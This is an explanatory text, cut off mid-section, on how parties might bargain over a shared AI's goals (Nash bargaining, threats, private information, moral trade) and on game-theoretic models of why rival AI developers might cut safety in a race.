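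Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights. If Ann's and Ben's weights add up to 1, the robot should make 90 staples when Ann's weight is below about 0.69, 50 of each item when it is between 0.69 and 0.91, and 90 paperclips when it is above 0.91. Each of the three batches is best for some weights, so the theorem does little to help Ann and Ben choose between them.

Giving people "equal weights" is ambiguous because utility has no natural unit. Multiplying all of one person's utilities by ten doesn't change their preferences, but it makes them count ten times as much when everyone's utilities are added up. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* derives equal weights by adding further axioms, but anyone who would do better under different weights has a reason to reject those axioms.

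*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes Harsanyi's theorem as the usual technical argument for building an AI that aggregates people's preferences, and criticises that approach on practical, political and foundational grounds. People can also dispute the theorem's conditions. *Measure of Morality* (2025), which states the theorem formally, assumes that society ranks gambles by expected utility. The economist Peter Diamond objected to that assumption in 1967. The assumption implies that if giving a single item to Ann is exactly as good as giving it to Ben, then tossing a coin for it is no better than giving it to Ann, though many people would call the toss fairer.

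### Bargaining over the weights

Ann and Ben will probably have to bargain. What each party gets if bargaining fails is the *disagreement point*. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that two parties with disagreement payoffs $d_1$ and $d_2$ should choose the feasible outcome that maximises

$$(u_1 - d_1)(u_2 - d_2),$$

with neither party ending up below their disagreement payoff. He showed that this is the only rule with four properties. It wastes nothing, it treats parties in identical positions identically, it doesn't depend on the units of anyone's utility, and removing an option that the parties would not have chosen doesn't change the result.

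Take two companies, Alder and Birch, that could run an AI together and share a profit of 1. If both get nothing without a deal, the disagreement point is (0, 0) and Nash's rule splits the profit 0.5/0.5. If Alder would earn 0.3 without a deal, the disagreement point is (0.3, 0). Alder keeps its 0.3 and the two split the remaining 0.7 equally, which gives 0.65/0.35. In general, Alder's share is

$$\frac{1 + d_A - d_B}{2}.$$

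Alder therefore gains 0.15 from an alternative it never uses. Suppose either company can spend 0.1 to build its own system, which would earn 0.3 without a deal. If only Alder builds one, it ends up with 0.55 and Birch with 0.35. If both do, they split the profit equally again, but each has wasted 0.1 and ends up with 0.4. The companies therefore face a prisoner's dilemma before they start negotiating.

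An AI developer or a government can build its own AI instead of sharing one. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) considers two nations that cannot agree on what a jointly owned AI should do. Both may then prefer to build separate systems, and the resulting arms race leaves each with less time to make its system safe. Critch says the work was mainly meant to make shared ownership attractive enough to avoid such a race.

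Some alternatives matter less than Nash's formula suggests. Ken Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky showed in 1986 that if parties take turns making offers, an alternative that Alder can get only by walking out makes no difference unless it is worth more than the 0.5 Alder would get anyway. Nobody would believe a threat to leave for 0.3. The 0.65/0.35 split applies when Alder earns the 0.3 while there is no deal, or when talks might collapse by accident.

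Nash's rule can also give surprising results when the parties can't simply divide money. If the cupboard stays empty until Ann and Ben agree, and they can agree to a lottery, the rule has the robot make 90 staples about 98% of the time and 50 of each item otherwise. If Ann can instead get supplies worth 30 to her from another department while they argue, she would still prefer any of the robot's batches, since even 90 staples are worth 36 to her. But the rule now selects 50 of each every time, and Ben's expected utility falls from about 80 to 50.

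The parties may not agree on the rule either. In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed that everyone should get the same fraction of the best they could hope for. If the disagreement point is an empty cupboard, their rule gives Ann and Ben each 80% of their best, by making 50 of each item about half the time and 90 staples the rest of the time. Ann does better under this rule (43 instead of 36), and Ben does better under Nash's (80 instead of 65). Both rules follow from reasonable axioms, so Ann and Ben can each sincerely argue for the one that suits them.

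### Threats

Alder's share depends only on the difference between $d_A$ and $d_B$, so Alder gains as much by making failure to agree worse for Birch as by making it better for itself. It can even gain from a threat that would hurt both companies. Suppose a lawsuit would cost Alder 0.1 and Birch 0.3. If Alder will certainly sue unless they reach a deal, the disagreement point moves from (0, 0) to (−0.1, −0.3) and Alder's share rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

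If the threat works, Alder never has to sue, so it loses nothing by making the threat. But Birch has to believe the threat, and it has reason to doubt it, because suing would leave Alder worse off than giving up. Alder therefore has a reason to commit itself to suing before talks start, perhaps by publicly promising its shareholders that it will. Birch has the same reason to commit itself to refusing anything below 0.5. If both do so, the lawsuit goes ahead and they lose the whole profit, even though both knew exactly what was at stake.

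A party can also bluff about how well it would do without a deal, which can push the others into giving it more weight. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) lists this as an unsolved problem for shared AI. Even a shared AI that learned everyone's goals perfectly would still have to find out what each party could do without the AI.

### When neither side knows what the other would accept

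Suppose a city uses an AI to route traffic, and a residents' association can veto any plan that sends delivery vans through its streets at night. The noise would do the residents £400,000 worth of harm, and permission is worth £600,000 to the delivery firms, so both sides would benefit if the firms paid the residents any amount between those figures. But each side knows only its own figure and thinks the other's could be anything from zero to £1 million.

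Each side now has a reason to hold out. The firms might get permission cheaply by pretending that it is worth little to them, and the residents might get more by exaggerating the harm. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no bargaining procedure can fully overcome this. Their theorem covers a buyer and a seller of a single item who care only about expected money value. Their private values are independent and could lie anywhere in two overlapping ranges. Then no procedure can have all of these features in equilibrium:

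- the sale goes through whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does;
- neither side expects to lose by taking part;
- nobody outside the deal pays a subsidy.

The difficulty is that making honesty worthwhile for both sides requires a subsidy. To have no reason to understate their value, the firms should pay only what the veto is worth to the residents, and to have no reason to overstate theirs, the residents should receive everything that permission is worth to the firms. In the example, the firms would pay £400,000 and the residents would receive £600,000, so somebody else would have to provide the other £200,000. On average, this subsidy is as large as all the gains from the deal.

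Suppose both values are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, in millions of pounds. In one simple procedure, each side writes down a price, and if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. There is an equilibrium in which a buyer with value $V$ and a seller with value $C$ write down

$$b = \tfrac{2}{3}V + \tfrac{1}{12} \qquad \text{and} \qquad a = \tfrac{2}{3}C + \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

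The firms offer about £483,000 and the residents ask for about £517,000, so the talks fail. In this equilibrium, the parties trade only when $V$ exceeds $C$ by at least 1/4, so they miss the 44% of worthwhile deals with the smallest gains. Their average gain is 9/64, compared with 1/6 if every worthwhile deal went through, so they capture 27/32, or about 84%, of the possible gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no voluntary procedure without a subsidy can achieve a higher average gain in this case.

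Losing 16% of the gains is tolerable, but real negotiators may lose more. Crawford (2015), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading*, replaced the assumption of equilibrium play with a model of limited strategic thinking that fits how people play unfamiliar games. Traders who assume that the other side will name a price at random bargain too hard and capture only a quarter of the possible gains. Traders who think one step further bargain less aggressively than in equilibrium and capture more than 84%.

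A fixed price is one way to avoid haggling. If the city sets a take-it-or-leave-it price of £500,000 for permission, neither side has any reason to misrepresent its value, and they capture 75% of the possible gains on average. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) showed that a fixed price can capture at least half of the possible gains if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. But someone without a stake in the deal has to set the price.

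The theorem has exceptions. Myerson and Satterthwaite gave one: if a seller's value can only be 1 or 4 and a buyer's only 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 leads to a trade exactly when the buyer values the good more than the seller does. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) found others, in which how much people value money depends on how much they have. It also notes that losses disappear as the number of buyers and sellers grows. But the firms can't turn to another seller, because only one association holds the veto.

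### Different beliefs about the future

Harsanyi's theorem also needs people to agree on the probabilities. According to *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023), it fails when they attach their own subjective probabilities to events. Critch worked out what a shared AI should do instead if its policy is to be Pareto-optimal by everyone's own lights. The AI should use each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that party. It should also keep changing the weights. After the AI observes $o$, party $i$'s weight becomes

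$$w_i' \propto w_i \, P_i(o),$$

where $P_i(o)$ is the probability that party $i$ had given to that observation.

Suppose two governments share an AI with equal weights, and one thinks a severe drought is 80% likely within ten years while the other thinks it is 20% likely. If the drought comes, their weights become proportional to 0.5 × 0.8 and 0.5 × 0.2, a ratio of 4:1 in favour of the first government. If it doesn't come, the ratio is 1:4. If the favoured government had also given a second outcome four times the probability the other did, its advantage would grow to 16:1.

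The formula looks like the usual one for updating beliefs on evidence, but here it determines whose goals the AI pursues. The parties accept it for the same reason people make bets. In an example Critch used in both papers, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, which is more than the 20 from an even split. No fixed weights can produce this deal, because the colour doesn't affect how much anyone enjoys the cake, so a robot with fixed weights would have no reason to respond to it.

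The bet gives one person the whole cake, which lowers Alice and Bob's combined total from the 40 they would get with an even split to 30. Anyone with a single view about the colour would expect this loss. Alice and Bob both like the deal only because at least one of them is badly wrong about the colour. It might be wiser for them to compare evidence first, but Critch assumes that they have already done so, in the sense that each knows what the other believes and still doesn't want to change their mind.

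Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a small agent of this kind and tested it on a simulated frozen lake. One principal believed that every move would succeed and wanted the agent to reach goal 1. The other believed that 20% of moves would slip and wanted it to reach goal 2. In a world without slipping, the agent first headed for goal 2. Each successful move cut the second principal's weight by 20% relative to the first's. After eight successful moves, it had fallen to 17% of its starting value, and the agent turned towards goal 1. In a world with slipping, the first move slipped, and the first principal's weight fell to zero because they had believed that slipping was impossible.

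Desai and colleagues also estimated how much the second principal, who lost out, expected to get as the run went on. That estimate fell sharply once the agent changed direction, and the researchers warned that a principal in this position might want to end the cooperation. Differing beliefs can therefore help people reach a deal, but they can also make it harder to keep.

### Vetoes and values that do not divide

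The residents' association bargained as a single party. If 50 households each had a veto instead, and each independently had a 95% chance of accepting a reasonable offer, the chance that all of them would accept would be about 8%. With 20 households, it would be about 36%.

Some would also refuse for strategic reasons. Suppose permission is worth £1 million to the firms, and the noise would do £20,000 of harm to each of 20 households, or £400,000 in total. If 19 of them have already settled for £20,000 each, the last can demand up to £620,000, so every household would like to sign last. If they all hold out for £60,000 each, the firms would have to pay £1.2 million, and they give up.

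Adding more people makes agreement harder when everyone must consent to one policy that applies to them all, whereas in an ordinary market it helps, because a buyer can turn to another seller. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite proved in 1990 that, for a broad class of such collective decisions with private information, the chance of agreement falls towards zero as the group grows, even when going ahead would almost certainly benefit the group as a whole. An AI's rules of behaviour look more like these decisions than like goods in a market.

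Majority voting stops holdouts from blocking an agreement, but it also removes the minority's protection. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill, points out that a majority could ban something a minority values highly, even if the majority cares little about it. Under a unanimity rule, the majority would have to offer the minority something in return for the ban.

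Some values are also hard to compromise on. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine Annie and Bob, who agree that spiritual worship matters most but worship different gods, and no activity counts as worshipping both. Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment, could strike a better bargain with either of them than they could with each other, although her values are less like theirs. The example suggests that people who share most of their values may still find it hard to agree on the rest.

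*Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* describes a disagreement of this sort about AI itself. Some people think a great future must remain recognisably human in its values, while others think it must be radically different, perhaps with AI successors in charge. Both groups want to avoid an obvious catastrophe, so they could work together for a long time before they had to confront their disagreement.

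### People outside the bargain

Nash's formula counts only the interests of the parties to the bargain. Suppose the profit of 1 that Alder and Birch share comes from an AI that does 2 worth of harm to people who live near its data centres. The formula still gives each company 0.5, and the neighbours have an effective weight of zero. The companies have to pay the neighbours if they can block the project, but otherwise the neighbours depend on the companies' goodwill or on the law.

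Some stakeholders could never take part in a bargain about an AI's values. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that much past moral progress came about because mistreated groups protested and organised. Chickens can't do this, and people kill around 200 million of them a day. People who don't exist yet can't do it either, and developers could design digital minds that never complain about how people use them. These groups' interests count only if someone taking part in the bargain cares about them.

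### Trade and abundance

People with different moral views can also make trades that both think improve the world, as Ord points out in *Moral Trade*. The blogger jefftk (2014) gives an example in *Counterfactual Trust*. One person is a vegetarian, and the other gives part of their salary to a charity for poor people abroad. Neither shares the other's cause, but the vegetarian could agree to donate if the donor gives up meat. Each would sacrifice something personally, either money or meat, but think the trade was a moral gain.

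Groups that disagree about an AI's behaviour can also trade concessions. Suppose two groups disagree about two of a shared AI's settings. One group values getting its way at 9 on the first setting and 1 on the second, and the other group values it at 1 and 9. If they toss a coin for each setting, each group can expect a total of 5. If each group gets its way on the setting it cares about more, each gets 9. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (2026) notes that real negotiations, including those over international agreements, usually cover several linked issues, so the parties often have something to trade.

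Moorhouse and MacAskill think that advanced AI could make such swaps far more valuable. In their largest example, most people want a pleasant, fairly conventional utopia, while a small group wants as much total happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the small group every other galaxy within reach, so each would get almost everything it wanted. Groups might also differ in which places they care about, when they want their share, and which risks they accept.

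Some resources can serve two views at once. If one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they could create a society whose members are both blissful and wise. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this a hybrid good. They also expect advanced AI to make deals easier to find and enforce, which would help with some of the failures described above.

Abundance does most to reduce conflict when people want only a limited amount. Suppose three groups each want at most 10 units of some resource. If there are only 15 units, they have a serious conflict. If AI raises the total to 1,000, all three can have everything they want for 3% of it. A fourth group that always wants more could take the remaining 970 units, so it would give up very little by letting the others have theirs. It should much prefer a deal to a fight that might destroy all the resources.

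Moral trade is a strong reply to the idea that conflicting values must lead to a bad result, because it doesn't require anyone to change their mind. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider it the most likely route to a future that achieves most of its potential value, if only a narrow range of futures would do so. MacAskill had previously put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it could be. Working through these arguments raised that estimate to between 5% and 10%, which still means losing most of the potential value in expectation.

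### Where the optimistic case is weak

Abundance does little to help two groups agree if both always want more. Whether they share 10 units or 970, every unit one group gets is a unit the other loses. Such views are unusual today, but Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that they could become more common, because very rich people will already have satisfied their limited wants and may be left with only unlimited ones. They add that this makes timing important, since people might now accept a modest share that would no longer satisfy them once they were rich.

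Moral trades can also invite pretence. The donor in jefftk's example has to trust that the vegetarian will donate, and each has to trust that the other wasn't going to do their part anyway. Someone already planning to give up meat next month could keep quiet about it and collect a donation first. Moral trade also needs a range of people with something to offer. If a few people hold nearly all the power, there may be nobody among them to bargain for a minority view.

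Threats are a more serious problem. Suppose Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. In an ordinary trade, Bob might pay Alice to treat her animals better. But Alice could also threaten to mistreat many more animals than she otherwise would unless Bob pays her. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never been there, because either she carries out the threat or he gives her resources that could have done some good.

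This also weakens the idea that those outside the bargain can rely on sympathisers inside it. The more Bob cares about animals or digital minds, the more Alice can gain by threatening to harm them. If he were indifferent to them, she would have no reason to use such threats to extort money from him.

Even rare threats could do great damage if it takes fewer resources to cause harm than to create something good. Suppose parties use 99% of resources to do good and 1% to carry out threats, and each unit of resources spent on threats does 100 times as much harm as the other units do good. The harm then slightly outweighs the good. These numbers are invented, but Moorhouse and MacAskill reach the same conclusion for many moral views, including those on which suffering counts for more than happiness. They also expect people with good values to make fewer threats, so those people could lose most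 of their resources even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

The natural remedy is to rule out threats and bargain from what would have happened if the parties had never met. In Nash's formula, this fixes the disagreement point before anyone can tamper with it. But the parties would have to agree on that baseline, and those with the most effective threats would have the least reason to. It can also be hard to tell a threat from a refusal to help. If Birch says it will stop sharing safety research with Alder unless Birch gets better terms, Alder may call that a threat while Birch calls it the end of a favour. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that a legal system that reliably prevented such threats would be both stable and acceptable to everyone, though they say they have not studied the subject in depth. Little has been published on it, partly because researchers worry that explaining how threats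 work would encourage people to make them.

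## Why might rival developers cut safety when all of them would prefer caution?

If Alder and Birch, the two companies bargaining over a shared AI, fail to agree, each can build its own. Suppose each company can either go carefully, testing every system before it builds the next, or go fast and skip most of the tests.

The numbers in this example are invented. Winning the race is worth 1, and losing it to a rival whose AI turns out to be safe is worth 0.2. If both companies choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one goes fast, it wins. A careful winner's AI is always safe, but a fast winner's AI causes a disaster with probability $p$, and then both companies get 0.

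If both companies are careful, each expects a payoff of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. If only one goes fast, it expects $1-p$ and its rival expects $0.2(1-p)$. If both go fast, each expects $0.6(1-p)$. Here are the payoffs when $p$ is 0.2, with Alder's first in each cell.

| $p = 0.2$ | Birch goes carefully | Birch goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Alder goes carefully | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.16, 0.8 |
| Alder goes fast | 0.8, 0.16 | 0.48, 0.48 |

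This is a prisoner's dilemma. Alder and Birch each do better by going fast, whatever the other does. So both go fast, and they end up with 0.48 each and a 20% chance of disaster, when they could have had 0.6 each and no disaster. Now suppose $p$ is 0.5.

| $p = 0.5$ | Birch goes carefully | Birch goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Alder goes carefully | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.1, 0.5 |
| Alder goes fast | 0.5, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.3 |

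Alder now prefers to be careful if Birch is, so this is an assurance game. The switch comes at $p = 0.4$, where going fast alone is worth as much as mutual caution. The companies are as selfish as before, and the only change is that they think going fast is more dangerous. Evidence that convinces both companies of the danger can therefore change which game they are playing.

Alder and Birch still have to trust each other. At $p = 0.5$, Alder should go carefully only if it thinks Birch is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. At $p = 0.8$, a likelihood above one-sixth is enough.

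They also have to share the belief. If Alder thinks $p$ is 0.5 and Birch thinks it is 0.2, Birch will go fast whatever Alder does. Alder would hold back if Birch did, but it knows Birch won't. By its own estimate, Alder then gets 0.3 from going fast and 0.1 from holding back, so it also goes fast, even though it thinks the race is as likely as not to end in disaster.

The switch comes earlier if a disaster is much worse than losing. In the tables it counts as 0, which is only slightly worse. If it counts as −1, the switch falls to $p = 0.2$, and if it counts as −9, to $p = 0.04$. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post from 2026, reaches a similar result for a choice between building superintelligence and not building it at all. There the switch comes at

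$$p^* = \frac{W}{W + D},$$

where $W$ is how good winning would be and $D$ is how bad doom would be, both compared with nobody building it. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% risk is enough to make this an assurance game. How bad it would be to lose the race makes no difference to the switch, because nobody loses if both sides hold off. One reader objected that leaders may value winning more than this suggests, since superintelligence might save them from ageing and death.

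### How much safety does a team give up?

Real developers can also choose levels of caution between careful and fast. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which $n$ teams each have a capability and choose a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and $1-e$ to every other team, where $e$ is the *enmity* between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, so at $e = 1$ a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

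Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, and that capabilities are equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to $\mu$. If a team lowers its safety level slightly, by $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning is worth $se$ more to it than letting another team win, so it gains $\varepsilon se/\mu$. But it would have won anyway with probability $1/n$, and in that case it has added $\varepsilon$ to the risk of disaster, which costs it $\varepsilon/n$. The two balance when

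$$s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

or at 1 if this is more than 1. Where the teams aren't already at full safety, doubling either the number of teams or the enmity between them halves the safety level.

If every team knows every team's capability, the safety level depends on the size of the leader's lead. With a lead of $\Delta$ and an enmity of $e$, the leader chooses a safety level of $\Delta/e$, up to a maximum of 1. For example, with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.6. The second team could match the leader's score only by lowering its own safety level to 0.3, which would make winning worth 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the second team has no reason to cut safety further. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster.

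In the model, a developer with a secure lead can be careful, as some people argue in reply to worries about racing. The leader takes every precaution when its lead is at least as large as the enmity between the rivals, so the more hostile they are, the larger the lead has to be.

With $\mu = 2$, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give the following probabilities of disaster.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, $e=1$ | 5 teams, $e=1$ | 2 teams, $e=0.5$ | 5 teams, $e=0.5$ |
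|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity between them make disaster more likely here. Surprisingly, so does more information, because it gives teams reasons to cut safety that they wouldn't have if they knew nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that learns it is weak has to take risks to have any chance of winning, and a leader that learns its rival is close behind cuts its safety level to stay ahead.

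Adding teams can reduce the danger if skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Under those conditions, mainly the weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With $\mu = 4$ and $e = 0.5$, for instance, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

### What rivals know about each other

The highest score always wins in that model, so even a tiny lead is decisive. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. In their model of two states, a parameter $m$ sets how decisive a lead is, and state $i$ wins with probability

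$$\frac{e^{mk_i}}{e^{mk_i} + e^{mk_j}},$$

where $k$ is a state's capability minus its safety level (and $e$ is now the usual mathematical constant). When $m$ is small, the winner is mostly lucky and a state gains little by cutting safety, so risk usually rises with $m$.

Luck also changes the effect of information. Two states that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are nearly level and race harder, or that they are far apart and relax. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the second effect is usually larger, so public knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. In one of their examples, with very hostile states, private knowledge becomes safer at $m = 6$, where a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning. Nobody knows how decisive a race for advanced AI would be, so we can't use these models to determine whether developers should reveal how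 far they have got.

### Leaders, laggards and safer technology

A developer that has fallen behind may be more dangerous than one that is level with its rival. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model two states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the states are only moderately hostile, or one is far behind, the trailing state doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. But if the trailing state is capable and faces a bitter rival, it will cut corners for a chance to win. In that case, the shared risk falls if it catches up.

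They also found that making a technology safer can be partly or wholly self-defeating, because states respond by taking more risks. This can happen to Alder and Birch too. Suppose they trust each other and both go carefully at $p = 0.5$. A research breakthrough then lowers $p$ to 0.3, which puts them in a prisoner's dilemma, so both go fast. The chance of disaster rises from 0 to 30%, and each company's expected payoff falls from 0.6 to 0.42. A bigger breakthrough would do much less harm. At $p = 0.01$ they still go fast, but the chance of disaster is only 1% and each expects 0.594, slightly below the original 0.6.

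In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change how fast they advance at any time. The firms' top speed is 1, and a safety threshold, representing things like the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed speed $g$. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, a disaster can strike and end both firms' profits. Each unit of capability a firm gains raises its own profits at rate $\alpha$ and lowers its rival's at rate $\beta$.

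Take $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and $g = 0.5$, and suppose that the rate of disasters is constant above the threshold. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, their capabilities grow faster by 0.5, which adds 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5 to the growth of their profits. When the disaster rate is below 0.5, that extra growth is worth the risk, and the firms cannot keep to a safe pace. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more profit growth, 0.5 × 2 = 1. When the disaster rate is above 1, slowing down is worthwhile even then, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. When the rate is between 0.5 and 1, the firms may either race or keep to the safe pace.

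In that middle range, between 0.5 and 1, the firms are in much the same position as Alder and Birch in the assurance game. Below 0.5, both firms earn more by racing together than by keeping to the safe pace together, so this is not a prisoner's dilemma. Above 1, a leader can gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing, because danger in Fudenberg and Koh's model depends on the most advanced system in existence, and the leader can remove it for a while by slowing down. Alder never gains by slowing down alone, because a careful company in the two-developer game can do nothing about the danger once its rival goes fast.

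A leader that is only a little above the threshold may pause and let its rival catch up, after which both keep to the safe pace. If safety is too far behind, the leader would lose too much by waiting, so it races on. Faster safety progress makes caution easier to sustain in this model. This is consistent with Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, because safety research here raises the speed at which firms can advance without danger, while in their model it makes a reckless choice less dangerous.

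Fudenberg and Koh also found that firms have more trouble keeping to a safe pace when they can hide new systems for a while before deploying them, because a firm can then build a lead before its rival reacts. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose a safety level only once, so they cannot react, which is one reason information looks so much worse in that model.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) sort the possibilities for rival states into four "worlds". They assume that a state which races accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, and they vary how bad each state thinks losing control of superintelligence would be. If both think it tolerable, both race. If both think it bad enough, each pauses whatever the other does. The other two worlds fall in between. One is an assurance game, in which each state prefers to pause if it expects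 the other to pause too. In the other, the leader pauses out of caution and the laggard races because the pause gives it a chance to overtake.

Roussel and colleagues argue that a pause is becoming more realistic because people increasingly see the danger, and they cite open letters and opinion polls. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe. Their model depends on what governments believe, and public opinion polls are weak evidence of that.

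### More developers

When more companies join a race, each has a smaller chance of winning and less control over the outcome. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they develop AGI, or AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. In the model, dividing the same total resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed, which raises the risk of existential catastrophe.

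When more than a certain number of firms compete, they all race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it might as well try to win. The game between Alder and Birch can work the same way with only two companies. If a disaster counts as −9 and $p$ is 0.2, each company expects −1.32 when both go fast. But if Alder alone slows down, it expects −1.64, because Birch is still just as likely to cause the disaster and Alder also loses the race.

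This could explain why some AI executives warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation while they keep spending billions on the technology. Their warnings could be sincere, but a firm might also want rules that keep out competitors.

In the larger model, if one firm can convince the others that it will put more into safety, they should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Such a commitment from Alder would not slow Birch in the prisoner's dilemma above, where Birch goes fast however careful Alder is. Firms in the larger model choose how hard to race, and a slower rival gives them less reason to hurry.

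### Safety as a public good

Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety knowledge grows at a fixed rate, as does *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of two identical powers racing towards AGI. In reality, safety research needs funding, and each developer would prefer that someone else provide it.

The economist Mancur Olson explained this kind of problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A *public good* is something that people can enjoy whether or not they helped to provide it. Olson argued that groups tend to provide too little of such goods, because each member bears the full burden of contributing but gets only a share of the benefit. He expected large groups to do worse than small ones unless they could compel members to contribute or reward those who did.

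Suppose an AI lab can spend $1 million on safety research that, once published, would be worth $4 million to the industry, divided equally among the labs. With three labs, each gets $1.33 million, so a lab gains even if it pays for the research alone. With five, each gets $0.8 million, so no lab will pay for it alone, although the industry would gain $3 million. If the benefit were instead divided by market share, a lab with half the market would get $2 million and might pay for the research itself. Olson expected that large members of a group would often pay for small ones in this way.

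Group size matters because each lab's share of the benefit shrinks as more labs join. Some safety research may be worth just as much to each lab however many others there are, but each may still wait for another to do it. If any one lab could do the work for a quarter of what it is worth to each of them, and all are equally likely to do it, the chance that nobody does is about 6% with two labs and 21% with ten.

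Racing makes free-riding more tempting. A lab that moves researchers and chips from building a stronger model to safety work falls behind, and its rivals can use its safety results. Emery-Xu and colleagues found a similar effect for precautions. In their basic model, only the winner's safety level affects the risk. If the loser's safety level matters equally, for example because both test dangerous prototypes, each state's own precautions reduce the risk less. With an enmity of 0.9 and states that don't know their capabilities, the safety level falls by up to 45%.

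Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate free-riding from the wish to win. In the paper's scenario, three labs race from an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds, because the other two bear the rest. When they race, the labs take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule limiting the computing power each lab puts into making its models more capable, they take 69 months, and the chance falls to about 4%.

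Free-riding explains only part of the difference in risk. When Gan removes the contest for first place but leaves the free-riding, over 90% of the difference disappears. That figure depends on which of the two is removed first, because free-riding also magnifies the effect of the contest. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the difference, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

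These figures describe a scenario, not a forecast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then made the contest strong enough for the labs to race at that speed. The contest therefore accounts for whatever part of the speed free-riding and impatience do not. A comparison within the model is more useful. If only one lab slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets much less of the benefit than under a rule that binds everyone.

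Gan also considers what would happen if every lab published its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and all of them would slow to the coordinated pace. Current practice is far from this, because open-source releases are late and incomplete, and foreign rivals can read them too.

But some safety work is not a public good. Businesses want AI that doesn't leak their data or delete their files, and a developer can charge more for it. Suppose that at $p = 0.2$, customers pay a careful company an extra 0.25, whether or not it wins the race. Alder and Birch would then be in an assurance game instead of a prisoner's dilemma. With an extra 0.35, each would be careful whatever the other did.

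This is a good reason to doubt that competition always erodes safety. But customers pay to avoid problems that they notice and that affect them. Someone who buys a coding assistant has little reason to pay extra to make its developer less likely to cause a global disaster, since most of the benefit goes to other people. Commercial incentives therefore do much more to improve everyday reliability than to prevent the rare catastrophes that these models describe.

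### How people behave in a simulated race

Most of these results come from equations, but Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a race for money. The 338 participants were matched in pairs, and each ran a company and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved a company forward 1 step, while Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps and also paid more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. The company ahead at the end won a prize, which the two split if they tied.

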